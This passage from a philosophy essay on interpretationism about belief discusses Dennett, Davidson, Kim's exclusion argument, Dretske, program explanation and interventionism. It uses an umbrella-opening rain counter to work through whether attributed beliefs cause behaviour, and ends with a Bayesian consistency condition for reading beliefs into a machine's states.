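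A pattern that allows compression can therefore be objective even if only some observers can see it. If someone rewrote one of the noisier frames as a string of letters and digits, we could no longer see the bars, but the short description would still exist. Similarly, we can describe much of human behaviour briefly in terms of beliefs and desires, but hardly any of it briefly in terms of photons and nerve cells.

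We can't tell what produced a pattern from the fact that it can be compressed. Dennett made a second set of frames by scattering dots more densely around five points in each row, then repeatedly replacing small groups of dots with whichever colour was in the majority. This also produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although the program contained no instruction to draw bars. He uses these frames against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that our talk of beliefs works because there are sentences in a language of thought written in the brain. Fodor may be right, but the success of that talk doesn't establish it, because many smaller processes could produce the same orderly behaviour. Dennett adds that putting beliefs into words makes them look more sharply defined than they are.

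Compression can't settle which of the rain counter's registers holds its belief either, because the count and the copy contain the same numbers.

### Davidson on interpreting a stranger

Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. He asked how someone could understand a stranger without knowing a word of his language. She can't tell what his sentences mean without some idea of what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. Davidson's solution was for her to record which sentences the stranger accepts in which circumstances, and to assume that he is mostly right and mostly consistent. If he says "es regnet" whenever it rains, her best guess is that the sentence means that it is raining and that he believes this when he says it. For Davidson, the facts about what people believe and mean are those that a fully informed interpreter could learn in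 this way.

Davidson also argued that Patrick's belief about Soylent explains his walk to the fridge only if it caused the walk. The two views are compatible because he thought that only events cause things, and that each mental event is also a physical event. An interpreter who says that Patrick remembered the bottle is describing an event in his brain that a physiologist could describe in other words. The interpreter's method determines which mental description fits the event, but it is the event that causes the walk. Davidson's position shows that someone can treat beliefs as a matter of interpretation and still think that they cause things, although whether an event's mental description makes any difference to what it causes is a further problem.

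Davidson and Dennett agree that two interpreters may describe the same person in different but equally good ways. They disagree about how serious this is. Davidson compares it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Temperature is still real when one thermometer reads 32° and another 0°, because both readings describe the same air. Dennett thinks the disagreement could go deeper. He imagines Brown and Jones, who use different interpretations of a woman called Ella to predict her behavior well over many years. Each interpretation sometimes fails, but not always on the same occasions. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he allowed for, as Brown did when Ella ordered the steak instead of the lobster. Dennett concludes that there might be no further fact about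 which of them has described her real beliefs.

The umbrella counter fits Davidson's comparison well. An observer who takes a count of 3 to mean the box is 89% sure the climate is wet, and one who takes it to mean 96%, make the same predictions about when the umbrella will open. But if an engineer gave the box a way to bet on tomorrow's weather, its bets could show which reading was better, because it ought to treat the chance of rain as about 63% on the first reading and about 73% on the second. Dennett makes the same point about thermostats. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the fewer interpretations fit it. Ella can act in a great many ways, so it is hard to believe that two interpretations of her could disagree about suicide and be equally good on everything else. Dennett shows that this is possible in principle, but he gives no real case.

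### Interpreting a creature that does nothing

Interpretationism clearly answers only part of the question of whether a belief can have no effects. On this view, a belief need not be a separate cause inside the believer, because it need not be a separate item at all. But interpreters identify beliefs by predicting behaviour, so it is unclear what they should say about a Weather Watcher, which has no behaviour.

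Dennett discusses a similar difficulty about the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those attitudes would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects this interpretation because it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs to fit.

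From the outside, a Weather Watcher is in much the same position. The second and third steps of the strategy are easy to apply. It has been watching a dark cloud, so it ought to believe that rain is coming, and if it dislikes getting wet, it ought to want the cloud to pass. The fourth step is to predict its behaviour, but we already knew that it would do nothing. In a footnote, Dennett considers whether there might be intelligent beings with no use for communicating, predicting or observing. He grants that there might be marvellous, invulnerable things like this, but can't see "what would lead us to call them intelligent". Weather Watchers do observe and predict, so the remark doesn't quite apply to them, but his definition of a believer still requires behaviour. Davidson is stricter and holds that only a creature that can interpret someone else's speech has beliefs.

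An interpreter could appeal to hypothetical behaviour, which Dennett's patterns already include, since the stockbroker's order would have had the same effect if he had moved his fingers differently. For a Weather Watcher, however, the interpreter would have to ask what it would do with a different body and perhaps with new mental equipment. Any true answer would have to depend on what is going on inside the Weather Watcher now, so the interpreter might as well look there first.

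Another of Dennett's examples suggests that internal activity can be enough. In *Real Patterns*, he describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. Patterns of cells can in principle form a general-purpose computer, so they could also form a machine that plays chess against itself. It would take up about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew which patterns stood for which moves could predict what the grid would do by working out White's best move. Otherwise she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

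The machine's moves are just more patterns of cells in this grid, and they affect nothing outside it. Yet Dennett treats the machine as a good case for the intentional stance. If he is right, a system can have beliefs without affecting its surroundings, as long as an interpreter can use the stance to predict something about what happens inside it. A Weather Watcher could then have beliefs. From its belief that rain is coming, an interpreter could predict that it will be uneasy all afternoon and surprised when the clouds break up, and could check these predictions by examining whatever serves as its brain.

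The interpreter would need a key that identifies which inner states are unease and which are surprise. Monti and colleagues had one for the man they asked about his father's name, because they had told him what to imagine for each answer. Nobody can give a Weather Watcher instructions and see whether it follows them. An interpreter who chose the key after the event could make almost any prediction come true, which is the same problem as with the lectern. One way to prevent this is to limit how complicated the key may be. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system is a good example of a pattern only if a short computer program could carry out the interpretation. A Weather Watcher might pass this test if its inner states formed a simple and stable system, but it would fail if the key kept needing new exceptions.

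None of this supports attributing a belief to the copy register, since no prediction about the rest of the box depends on it. Dennett also says that an inner feature can be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system, and the copy regulates nothing. An interpretationist can say that the box as a whole has a simple belief about the climate without locating the belief in the copy.

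### Do attributed beliefs exist without being real?

Stich thought that much of what Dennett said was close to the truth, but wanted to remove two things from it. One was the emphasis on ideal rationality. Dennett's rules give a system the beliefs it *ought* to have, and people often fall short. For example, a shopkeeper who knows the price and sees the banknote ought to have a correct belief about the change, but he may still hand over the wrong amount. Dennett can lower his estimate of the shopkeeper's rationality, and he accepts that in bad enough cases there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes. That is reasonable for a man who is deceiving himself about his marriage, but harder to accept for ordinary slips in arithmetic, where we could usually find out what went wrong by asking.

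Stich's other target was instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only devices for making predictions. Dennett had called beliefs "idealized fictions" in 1978, and Stich complained that Dennett would promise to make everyday talk of beliefs respectable and then, scarcely a page later, say that strictly there were no beliefs. Stich reconciled the two positions by reading Dennett as replacing untidy everyday concepts with cleaner ones that keep whatever is worth keeping.

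He also saw why Dennett found instrumentalism attractive. Some philosophers identify the belief that snow is white with one type of brain state. If scientists then found that people who share the belief have no type of brain state in common, those philosophers would have to conclude that there is no such belief. This would matter because we hold people responsible for acting on their beliefs. Such findings would not threaten beliefs as Dennett understands them, because they imply almost nothing about how the brain works. By 1991 Dennett was calling his position mild realism, and he left it to others to decide whether it was really a kind of instrumentalism.

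The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues more bluntly in his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs* that beliefs exist but are not real. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, in their introduction to a symposium on the book in *Studia Semiotyczne*, also titled *Unreal Beliefs*, explain this by comparing beliefs with chairs. Chairs exist, but the category of chairs isn't one found in nature. Posłajko counts a property as real only if it is natural, which means that the things that have it are objectively alike, that it features in causal explanations, and that it is suitably related to the fundamental properties of physics. He argues that belief fails on all three counts. Two people can both truly be said to believe it will rain without any objective similarity between them that makes this true.

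Posłajko and Dennett disagree partly about the word "real", since Dennett requires only a pattern that supports predictions for a belief to be real. But they also disagree about the world. Dennett thinks that two people who expect rain have something objective in common that a physicist could overlook, even if their brains are very different. Posłajko needs to explain why it is so useful to group them together if they have nothing objective in common.

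In his reply in the symposium, Tad Zawidzki tries to supply what Posłajko says is missing. He uses the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. As Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski summarise it, Zawidzki offers two candidates for the mechanism. Natural selection could favour creatures whose behaviour fits the intentional stance, or a community could shape its members' minds by treating beliefs as commitments they must live up to. A woman who says that the shop is shut and then sets off to buy milk there will have to explain herself, and the expectation of having to explain helps keep what people say in line with what they do.

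Zawidzki's mechanisms would give us a good reason to treat human beliefs as a kind, but no reason to include the thoughts of a Weather Watcher whose ancestors were also rooted. Natural selection can't favour a thought that makes no difference to survival, and neighbours can't hold a creature to commitments it never expresses. Witold Hensel raises a more general difficulty in the same symposium, which is that accounts of natural kinds as permissive as Boyd's also include categories that depend on human convention. Showing that belief is a kind in this sense may therefore not show that it is real in the sense Posłajko denies.

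Posłajko also argues that the everyday concept of belief is mistaken, because it allows us to infer that a believer has an inner state that causes her behaviour. He wants to replace it with a thinner concept that doesn't imply this. Bruno Mölder, an interpretationist, agrees that beliefs are not natural kinds, but objects to this proposal in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*. He argues that if the everyday concept carries the false implication, ordinary statements about beliefs are currently false, which is close to saying that there are no beliefs. If people adopted the thinner concept, it would fit the facts, and Posłajko's own standard would then make him a realist. Mölder thinks it simpler to suppose that everyday talk never implied anything so specific about inner states. Joanna Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, suggests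 that it may seem to because we understand one another's minds as a whole and largely without words, but have to break this understanding into separate beliefs to talk about it.

Posłajko had earlier set a dilemma for interpretationists. If ordinary interpreters decide what people believe, nobody can ever ascribe a belief wrongly. If an ideal interpreter decides, her ascriptions may be nothing like the ones people make. Mölder answers that a person has the beliefs that are *canonically ascribable* to her, whether or not anyone ascribes them. A canonical ascription combines the evidence from her behaviour, her surroundings, her background and her other mental states, and would not need revising if someone made it. Ordinary people can make such ascriptions, but they can also ascribe beliefs wrongly.

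Posłajko also objects that interpretation then seems redundant. Boulders are just rocks more than 25.6 cm across, and nobody thinks that they depend on interpretation. Mölder replies that once we have fixed the size, the word "boulder" applies automatically, whereas every ascription of belief takes judgement that no set of rules can fully capture. This reply isn't enough by itself, because a doctor may also need judgement to diagnose pneumonia, and her judgement doesn't give the patient pneumonia. Mölder has to add that, unlike an infection, a belief is not a hidden condition that could show the best interpretation to be wrong, a claim that representationalists deny.

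Mölder's account seems to leave more room than Dennett's for Weather Watchers to have beliefs, because only one of his four kinds of evidence is behaviour. An interpreter could still use the cloud, the creature's history and whatever else she had ascribed to it. But the requirement that an ascription should not need revising rules out little when the creature never does anything that could force a revision. Several incompatible ascriptions might all meet it, and Mölder would need evidence from inside the creature to choose between them.

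In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, which lets people use the intentional stance without settling whether a system really believes anything. We can say that a language model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be most helpful, and predict that it will give that solution. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that anyone who thinks interpretationism may be true should also count a model's success in coining and using new names as some evidence that it has real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have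 quasi-desires, and that we will eventually have to decide which systems have the real thing. Using Chalmers's term doesn't prevent anyone from deciding that later. The term is less useful for Weather Watchers, which may have real beliefs but have no quasi-beliefs because they have no behaviour to interpret.

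## Whether a belief can explain behaviour without causing it

If beliefs are like centres of gravity, as Dennett suggested, they might explain what a system does while something else causes it. Davidson would have objected that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Fred Dretske also thought that a belief helps explain behaviour only if it is causally relevant. The main reason to separate explaining from causing is an argument that physical states leave beliefs nothing to cause.

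### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this argument in a series of books and articles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates it with Jennie, who eats a peach. Suppose she reaches for it because she believes it is ripe. The argument has five premises:

- *Supervenience*: whenever someone has a belief, she has it because she is in some physical state that guarantees it.
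- *Distinctness*: the belief is not the same thing as that physical state, because people with rather different brains could share it.
- *Completeness*: if a physical event has a cause at a given moment, it has a sufficient physical cause at that moment.
- *Exclusion*: an event has only one sufficient cause at a given moment, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him.
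- *No overdetermination*: ordinary actions are not like the man with two bullets in him.

Supervenience and Completeness follow Kim's 2009 wording, as quoted in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*. Completeness implies that something physical, presumably a state of Jennie's brain, was enough to move her arm. Distinctness implies that her belief is something other than that physical cause. If the belief was also enough to move her arm, the movement had two sufficient causes at once. The last two premises rule that out, so the belief did not move her arm.

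Because of supervenience, the argument also applies when one thought is supposed to cause another. Suppose that believing the peach is ripe leads Jennie to believe it will be sweet. Some brain state guarantees her second belief, so the first belief could produce the second only by producing that brain state, which already has a sufficient physical cause. The argument therefore applies to the Weather Watcher as much as to Jennie. If it is sound, the creature's belief that rain is coming doesn't even cause its unease.

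Kim thought that anyone who accepted both Supervenience and Distinctness would have to conclude that beliefs cause nothing. He took this as a reason to give up Distinctness rather than accept the conclusion.

Completeness has good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports the argument that physicists have explained many physical events without needing a separate mental cause. An argument from the conservation of energy is weaker than it looks, because conservation laws don't specify what kinds of energy exist, and a non-physical mind might redistribute the energy in a brain without adding any. Nobody needs such arguments for the rain counter, because an engineer can follow the process from the register to the motor to the umbrella without finding a gap.

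Exclusion is easier to doubt. Two causes for every action would be an extraordinary coincidence only if they were independent, and Supervenience says that the brain state guarantees the belief. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Both Gus and his foot hurt her, and nobody thinks this needs a coincidence. If the argument works, it also shows that storms and payments cause nothing, since they too can consist of many different physical arrangements. Some philosophers take that as a sign that a premise is false. Others answer that we still need to know *how* such things can be causes, and that finding more cases of the same problem doesn't explain it.

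Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, denies Distinctness instead. If every mental property is a physical property, there is no separate mental property for the physical one to exclude. He can allow that people with different brains share a belief, because he identifies particular instances of mental properties with particular instances of physical ones. Jennie's instance of believing that the peach is ripe is an instance of one brain property, and her brother's may be an instance of another. Critics reply that we can still ask whether Jennie's instance moves her arm because it is a belief or only because it is a certain pattern of firing neurons.

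### Dretske's soprano

A soprano who sings a plea on a high note may shatter a glass. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske pointed out that the meaning of her words is irrelevant to this effect, since the glass would have broken even if the sounds had meant nothing. Elsewhere he compared the content of a belief to a brick's having come from Hoboken, which is irrelevant to why the brick broke a window. The note is a single event with both a pitch and a meaning. A belief could likewise be a brain event that causes behaviour without its content making any difference, so identifying beliefs with brain events isn't enough to show that their content helps explain behaviour.

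Beliefs can be compared in this way because what they are about often depends on things outside the believer's head. Jennie's belief is about peaches partly because she, and the people she learned the word from, have dealt with peaches. The neurons that move her arm respond to other neurons, not to that history. The rain counter with a turnstile for a sensor raised the same worry.

Dretske accepted that content does not set off a movement, but looked for its effects elsewhere. His *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) defines a triggering cause as an event or condition that comes before an effect and is regularly followed by it. A structuring cause is an event that causes a triggering cause to produce its effect. If a wet Tuesday takes the count from 2 to 3, the new count triggers the motor. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the register to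 the motor last spring.

He also redefined the behaviour to be explained as the whole process in which an inner state produces a bodily movement, rather than the movement alone. So when we ask why Lilian raised her hand in class, we are asking why a certain state of her brain makes her hand go up. That state came to control her hand while she was learning how to behave at school, because it reliably indicated that a raised hand would get the teacher's attention. What her belief is about therefore helps to explain why it has its effects.

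This gives content a causal role, but it plays that role when Lilian's brain forms its connections, before today's lesson begins. We usually think that what she believes matters to what she does now. A further objection is that learning may depend only on local events in the brain. If someone had produced the same sensations of success at the same moments without a teacher present, Lilian's brain would have formed the same connections. Dretske can reply that she in fact had those sensations because raising her hand worked, and that the connections would not have formed if it hadn't. This reply relies on the idea that whether one thing causes another depends on what would have happened without it.

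Dretske's account fits the rain counter less well than it fits Lilian. The engineer connected the register to the motor because she believed that the register tracked rain, and she would have done the same even if she had been wrong about the sensor. Her belief was a structuring cause, but the content of the box's count played no part in why the register was connected to the motor. A box that tried out different connections and kept the ones that left the roof dry would be a better example for this account.

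Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, argues that Dretske conceded too much in allowing that a state with no meaning could have had the same effects. In his example, Thrifty Theo wants to buy briquets in bulk for his grill. He doesn't know that they are compressed coal dust and couldn't pick one out, but he can look up a dealer and trust what the dealer sells him. In a community that used the word "briquets" for something else, a man with the same brain would want that other substance and come home with it. Lalor concludes that Theo's desire has causal powers that depend on his surroundings as well as his brain, and that we miss them if we think of behaviour as bodily movement.

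Lalor is right that facts about Theo's brain wouldn't tell us what ends up in his grill. But the dealer's stock and the community's way of using the word explain the difference between the two purchases through ordinary physical steps. It isn't clear that the content of Theo's want explains anything those facts don't. The example also doesn't affect the umbrella case. With the turnstile in place, the same umbrella opens over the same roof, and the only change is that we can no longer describe this as the box preparing for rain.

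Colin Allen's defence of content, which Lalor also discusses, starts from counterfeit money. A good counterfeit bill buys as much as a real one, but if nearly all bills were fake, none would buy anything. Similarly, one brain state might have its usual effects without its usual content, but it doesn't follow that every state of that kind could. The argument works for money because shopkeepers' trust depends on how many fakes there are. For beliefs, we would need a similar account of how the content of other states keeps a given state working, such as a learning process that weakens connections when they stop being useful.

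### Jackson and Pettit's flask

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way for a property to explain an effect without producing it. *Program explanation: a general perspective* (1990) describes a closed glass flask that cracks as the water heating inside it reaches boiling point. One explanation is that the water was so hot. Another is that a particular group of molecules struck a particular bond in the glass with enough momentum to break it.

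Jackson and Pettit think that both explanations are correct but that only the momentum produced the crack. The high temperature made it practically certain that some molecules or other would hit some bond hard enough to break it. But it was not an earlier cause of the momentum of the molecules that did so, because temperature is a statistic about the motion of all the molecules, including those. It did not act alongside the momentum either, since the momentum was enough by itself to break the bond. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although only the machinery produces them. They say that the temperature "programs for" a cause of the crack.

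The explanation by temperature also contains information that the explanation by molecules lacks. Someone who knows only which molecules broke the bond might think the flask would have survived if those molecules had missed, but anyone who knows how hot the water was can tell that other molecules would soon have broken it.

If beliefs work like this, Jennie's belief ensures that she has some brain state that moves her hand towards the peach, but the belief itself does not move it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as giving mental properties causal *relevance* but not causal *efficacy*. The view is consistent with Completeness, and it avoids overdetermination because only the brain state produces the movement.

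Suppose, for example, that the rain counter's register holds a 5 this morning. An engineer can explain the open umbrella by tracing the voltages that represent the 5. The observer on the roof can explain it by saying that the box was at least 89% sure of a wet climate, which is how she reads a count of 3 or more. Her explanation omits the exact count, but it implies that a count of 3, 4 or 12 would have opened the umbrella too. Given the wiring, if the box is at least 89% sure, the register must be in one of the states that start the motor.

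A 5 in the copy register is an excellent sign of a 5 in the count but does not ensure it, so the copy does not program for anything in this sense. If someone sets the copy to 5 by hand, the count may still be −2. But making "at least 89% sure" true of the box, under the observer's translation, requires putting the count at 3 or higher.

One difficulty is to say where producing stops and programming starts. The momentum of a group of molecules may be related to smaller events in the same way that temperature is related to momentum. If only the very smallest events produce anything, then boiling water, motors and umbrellas merely program, and beliefs are no different from them in this respect. Another difficulty is that a state needs very little in order to program. The observer could define the box as "cheerful" whenever its count is 3 or more, and its cheerfulness would then ensure, as reliably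 as its confidence does, that the motor runs. Program explanation shows how an attributed state could be relevant to behaviour, but it gives no reason to call that state a belief.

### Giving Dennett's beliefs a causal role

Dennett's remarks about whether beliefs are causes support different answers. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* (2017), reads him as accepting in the 1980s that they are not. But in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett complained that reading him this way depended on too simple an idea of causation, and said that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has found a causal power. He never tied this remark to a theory of causation, so Eronen uses Woodward's, on which a belief causes behaviour if intervening on the belief would change the behaviour.

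In Eronen's example, Jim says that he is going to get a cup of coffee, and Jane predicts that he will walk to the kitchen, where there is a fresh pot. To be good at predicting Jim, she must also know what he would do if his beliefs were different, for example that he would probably go straight to the cafeteria if he believed the pot was empty. Changing Jim's belief about the pot would plausibly change where he goes, and on Woodward's theory that makes the belief a cause, whether or not a sentence about coffee is stored in his brain.

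Eronen adds that psychologists already intervene on beliefs. In misinformation experiments, participants watch a video of, say, a pickpocket in a black hat, and researchers later tell them that the hat was red. Many then report a red hat. With random assignment and a control group, the difference in reports is probably due to the misinformation, but participants' beliefs may not have changed. Someone might say "red" only to avoid contradicting the experimenter. If that happens often, the misinformation affects reports without changing beliefs, and the experiment isn't a proper intervention on belief. Researchers would have to rule this out, for instance by offering money for correct answers.

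A barometer predicts storms without causing them, so predictive success alone would not show that beliefs are causes, and Eronen does not claim that it does. He says we are justified in regarding beliefs as real causes if they are widely predictive, pass Woodward's test and are *robust*, meaning that people can detect or measure them in several independent ways. He compares beliefs to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores. Its relation to the movements of individual air molecules is too complicated to work out, but climate scientists can find it in many independent records and treat it as real.

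This is more than Dennett wanted, and Eronen admits that it conflicts with Dennett's idea of beliefs as abstracta. He calls his own position the interventionist stance. It keeps the part of Dennett's view that many people find attractive, which is that Jim can have a belief about the coffee even if no particular part of his brain is that belief.

### Can anyone intervene on the 89%?

Suppose the count is 2 and the umbrella is closed. Under the observer's usual translation, the box is 80% sure that the climate is wet. To make the box 89% sure, someone has to raise the count to 3, and the umbrella then opens. That person seems to have changed what the box believed, and the new belief seems to have opened the umbrella.

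Michael Baumgartner's objection to interventionist accounts of the mental applies here. Woodward's test requires changing the percentage while the other variables, including the count, stay constant. But the count determines the percentage by definition, so it makes no sense to change the percentage to 89 while the count stays at 2. If no such intervention is possible, the percentage does not cause the umbrella to open. The same reasoning applies to Jim, since his belief can't change while everything physical about him stays the same.

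Eronen, following Woodward's later work, replies that when we intervene on X, the test should not require us to hold fixed any variable tied to X by definition, composition or supervenience. He argues that scientists already work this way. Someone who studies whether a newspaper's editorial policy affects how people vote does not try to change the policy while keeping every editor, memo and printed page the same. If the test required that, no policy could ever count as affecting an election.

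With the exception in place, raising the count to 3 is an intervention on the attributed belief, and the umbrella opens. The exception doesn't help the copy, because the count sets the copy by an ordinary causal process, not by definition. Anyone testing the copy must therefore still hold the count fixed, and the copy fails as before.

Even so, an instruction to change the percentage may be too vague to have a definite result. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discuss a similar problem with total cholesterol, which combines one kind that raises the risk of heart disease with another that seems to lower it. Nobody can say what raising the total by ten points would do without knowing which kind went up. The same problem can arise with the coarser belief that a wet climate is more likely than a dry one, which the box has whenever its count is above zero. Someone could give the box this belief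 by setting the count to 1, which leaves the umbrella closed, or to 5, which opens it.

The observer can also change the percentage by changing her assumptions about rainfall. If she switches to her alternative figures, a count of 2 becomes 90% instead of 80%, and the umbrella stays closed. So making the box "at least 85% sure" opens the umbrella if we add 1 to the count, but not if we change the observer's assumptions. We can avoid this ambiguity by fixing the translation from counts to percentages first and treating it as part of the definition. Under the original translation, only a count of 3 or more makes the box at least 85% sure, and every way of reaching such a count opens the umbrella. The intervention then has a definite effect, but only relative to that translation, and nothing inside the box determines which translation to use.

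Baumgartner's second objection is that the exception, which allows the count to change with the percentage, makes the percentage a cause of the umbrella's opening by definition. No experiment could then distinguish a box in which the percentage is a cause from one in which it merely accompanies the count. Eronen answers that real beliefs depend on many physical variables. Changing any one of them may affect behaviour only in special circumstances, whereas changing the belief affects it reliably. Investigation is needed to find out whether a system has a higher-level variable with such reliable effects.

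This is a good answer for Jim, but it doesn't fit a single rain counter, where each count matches one percentage and switching between them adds nothing. It seems better to follow Robb here and say that "89% sure" and "a count of 3" are two names for the same state. The percentage is useful only when we compare several boxes. Suppose an engineer makes some boxes for regions where it rains on two days in three in wet climates and one day in three in dry ones, and others for regions where it rains on three days in four in wet climates and one day in four in dry ones. She sets the first kind to open the umbrella at a count of 3, which is 89%, and the second at a count of 2, which is 90%. The rule "the umbrella opens when the box is at least 85% sure" is true of both kinds, but no single rule about the count is true of both. Someone who knew the percentage rule could predict when a third kind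 of box made by the same engineer would open its umbrella.

Eronen would probably not grant the counter a belief. He says that we have no clear idea of how to intervene on the "beliefs" of a thermostat, just as we have none of how to change an animal's species. That seems wrong about the counter, since a fixed translation tells us exactly how to intervene. His requirement of robustness is a better reason for doubt. We can find out how sure the box is only by reading the count and translating it. Jane, however, can learn what Jim believes about the coffee by asking him, watching where he goes, or offering him a bet.

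### What causing would have to be

The claim that an attributed belief explains without causing is true on some theories of causation and false on others. For the umbrella counter, with the translation fixed and a count of 3, they come out as follows:

| To cause the umbrella to open is to | Does the box's being 89% sure cause it? |
|---|---|
| Produce the opening by a physical process | No. The register and the motor produce it, and the percentage at most programs for them. |
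| Be sufficient for the opening without a rival (Kim) | Only if being 89% sure just is having a count of 3 |
| Be something without which the umbrella would have stayed closed | Yes. At 80% it would have stayed closed. |
| Pass Woodward's original test, with the count among the variables | No. Nobody can change the percentage while holding the count fixed. |
| Pass the revised test | Yes |

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer also used dependence to defend mental causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They asked whether the effect would have lacked the relevant property if the cause had not been, for example, a decision to turn on the light. Critics objected that the mental property contributes nothing, because the finger would still flip the switch if the decision kept its physical properties but was no longer a decision. LePore and Loewer replied that the same test would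 also rule out the physical properties. If Gus's decision had had different physical properties but had still been a decision to turn on the light, he would still have flipped the switch. Likewise, the umbrella would still open at 3 if the engineer replaced the electronic register with gears that keep the same count, but few people would conclude that the electronics had done nothing.

Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, goes further and argues that the exclusion argument and its premises fit poorly with any systematic view of causation. The table gives this some support. Exclusion sounds obvious if we imagine two candidates for a single act of producing an effect. It sounds much less obvious if causes are whatever an effect depends on, since an effect can depend on many things at once.

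Some philosophers would set the theories aside and identify causes by looking at explanations. They say that psychologists and ordinary people explain actions by beliefs, and that a cause is simply whatever appears in a good causal explanation. On that view, a belief could not causally explain behaviour without being a cause of it. But whether an explanation is good depends partly on what people want to know, and it is doubtful that what causes behaviour depends on that too.

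An interpretationist who wants beliefs to explain without causing is therefore best off saying that causing means producing. She then has to say that the temperature of the water in the flask and the brittleness of a window broken by a stone also explain without causing.

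## The mathematics of reading beliefs into a system's states

The observer on the roof reads a count of 3 as "89% sure the climate is wet". She could instead have used a rule that reads 3 as 89% sure, 4 as 12% sure and 5 as certain. The voltages in the register don't rule this out, but it seems wrong, because the count goes from 3 to 4 only after another wet day, which shouldn't make the box less sure that the climate is wet. A good rule should make the box's beliefs respond to evidence as beliefs ought to. Virgo and colleagues expressed this requirement as an equation.

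### A machine, a model and a map

The machine is the physical system. It has a set of possible internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and input. The rain counter's states are the whole numbers, its inputs are +1 and −1, and its next state is always the present state plus the input. An engineer can discover this rule by experiment.

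The interpreter supplies the model, which lists hypotheses about something hidden from the machine, such as whether the climate is wet or dry. For each hypothesis $h$, the model gives the probability $\phi(s \mid h)$ of each input $s$. The interpretation map then assigns a belief to every internal state, and $\psi(h \mid y)$ is the probability that a machine in state $y$ supposedly gives to hypothesis $h$.

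The map has to satisfy a consistency condition. Whenever the machine can go from state $y$ to state $y'$ on receiving the input $s$,

$$\psi(h \mid y') = \frac{\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h)}{\sum_{g} \psi(g \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid g)}.$$

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the input under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The left-hand side is the belief that the map assigns to the machine's new state. With a consistent map, letting the machine run and then translating its new state gives the same belief as translating its present state and then applying Bayes' rule. Virgo and colleagues use "reasoner" to mean a machine together with one consistent interpretation of it.

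### Checking the counter

Suppose it rains on two days in three in a wet climate and on one day in three in a dry one, and that a count of 0 means the two climates are equally likely. A rainy day is twice as likely in a wet climate, so it doubles the odds of "wet". A dry day halves them. After $w$ wet days and $d$ dry days, the odds are $2^{w-d}$ to 1, and $w-d$ is exactly the number in the register. At a count of $k$, therefore,

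$$\psi(\text{wet} \mid k) = \frac{2^k}{2^k + 1}.$$

A count of 3 gives 8/9, or 89%. If tomorrow is wet, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{3}} = \frac{16}{17},$$

which is what the map assigns to a count of 4. If tomorrow is dry, Bayes' rule gives 4/5, which the map assigns to a count of 2. The same holds at every count, so the map is consistent. The box itself never multiplies or divides anything. It adds and subtracts 1, and the map turns the sums into multiplications, much as a slide rule does.

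Some models would not have worked. Suppose the observer assumes that it rains on three quarters of days in a wet climate and half of days in a dry one. A rainy day then multiplies the odds of a wet climate by 3/2 and a dry day multiplies them by 1/2, so one of each multiplies the odds by 3/4. But one of each also returns the count to where it started, and the map can assign only one belief to each count. With these rates, the only consistent maps assign the box certainty about the climate from the start, which no later day changes.

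Virgo and colleagues also cover hidden facts that change over time. Tracking something that changes is called filtering, and the condition is the same except that the new belief is about its present state. Suppose the climate has a one-in-ten chance of switching between wet and dry after each day, and it still rains two days in three in the wet climate and one day in three in the dry one. Starting from 50%, a wet day raises the probability of "wet" to 67%, and the chance of a switch brings it back to 63%. If the next day is dry, the probability falls to 46%, then rises to 47% after allowing for a switch. But the counter is back at 0, which was supposed to mean 50%, and every other starting figure also leads to a mismatch. Someone who thinks the climate can change should give less weight to old evidence, but the counter gives a wet day from last year as much weight as one from last week.

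Under the equation, an interpreter can therefore treat the counter as believing in a fixed climate with certain pairs of rates, but not in a climate that keeps switching.

### One counter, many beliefs

The restriction still leaves her a lot of freedom. If the rates are 3/4 and 1/4, a wet day triples the odds and a dry day divides them by three. These changes also cancel, so the new map is consistent too. The two readings compare as follows:

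| Count | Wet climate, rates 2/3 and 1/3 | Rain tomorrow | Wet climate, rates 3/4 and 1/4 | Rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 1/2 | 50% |
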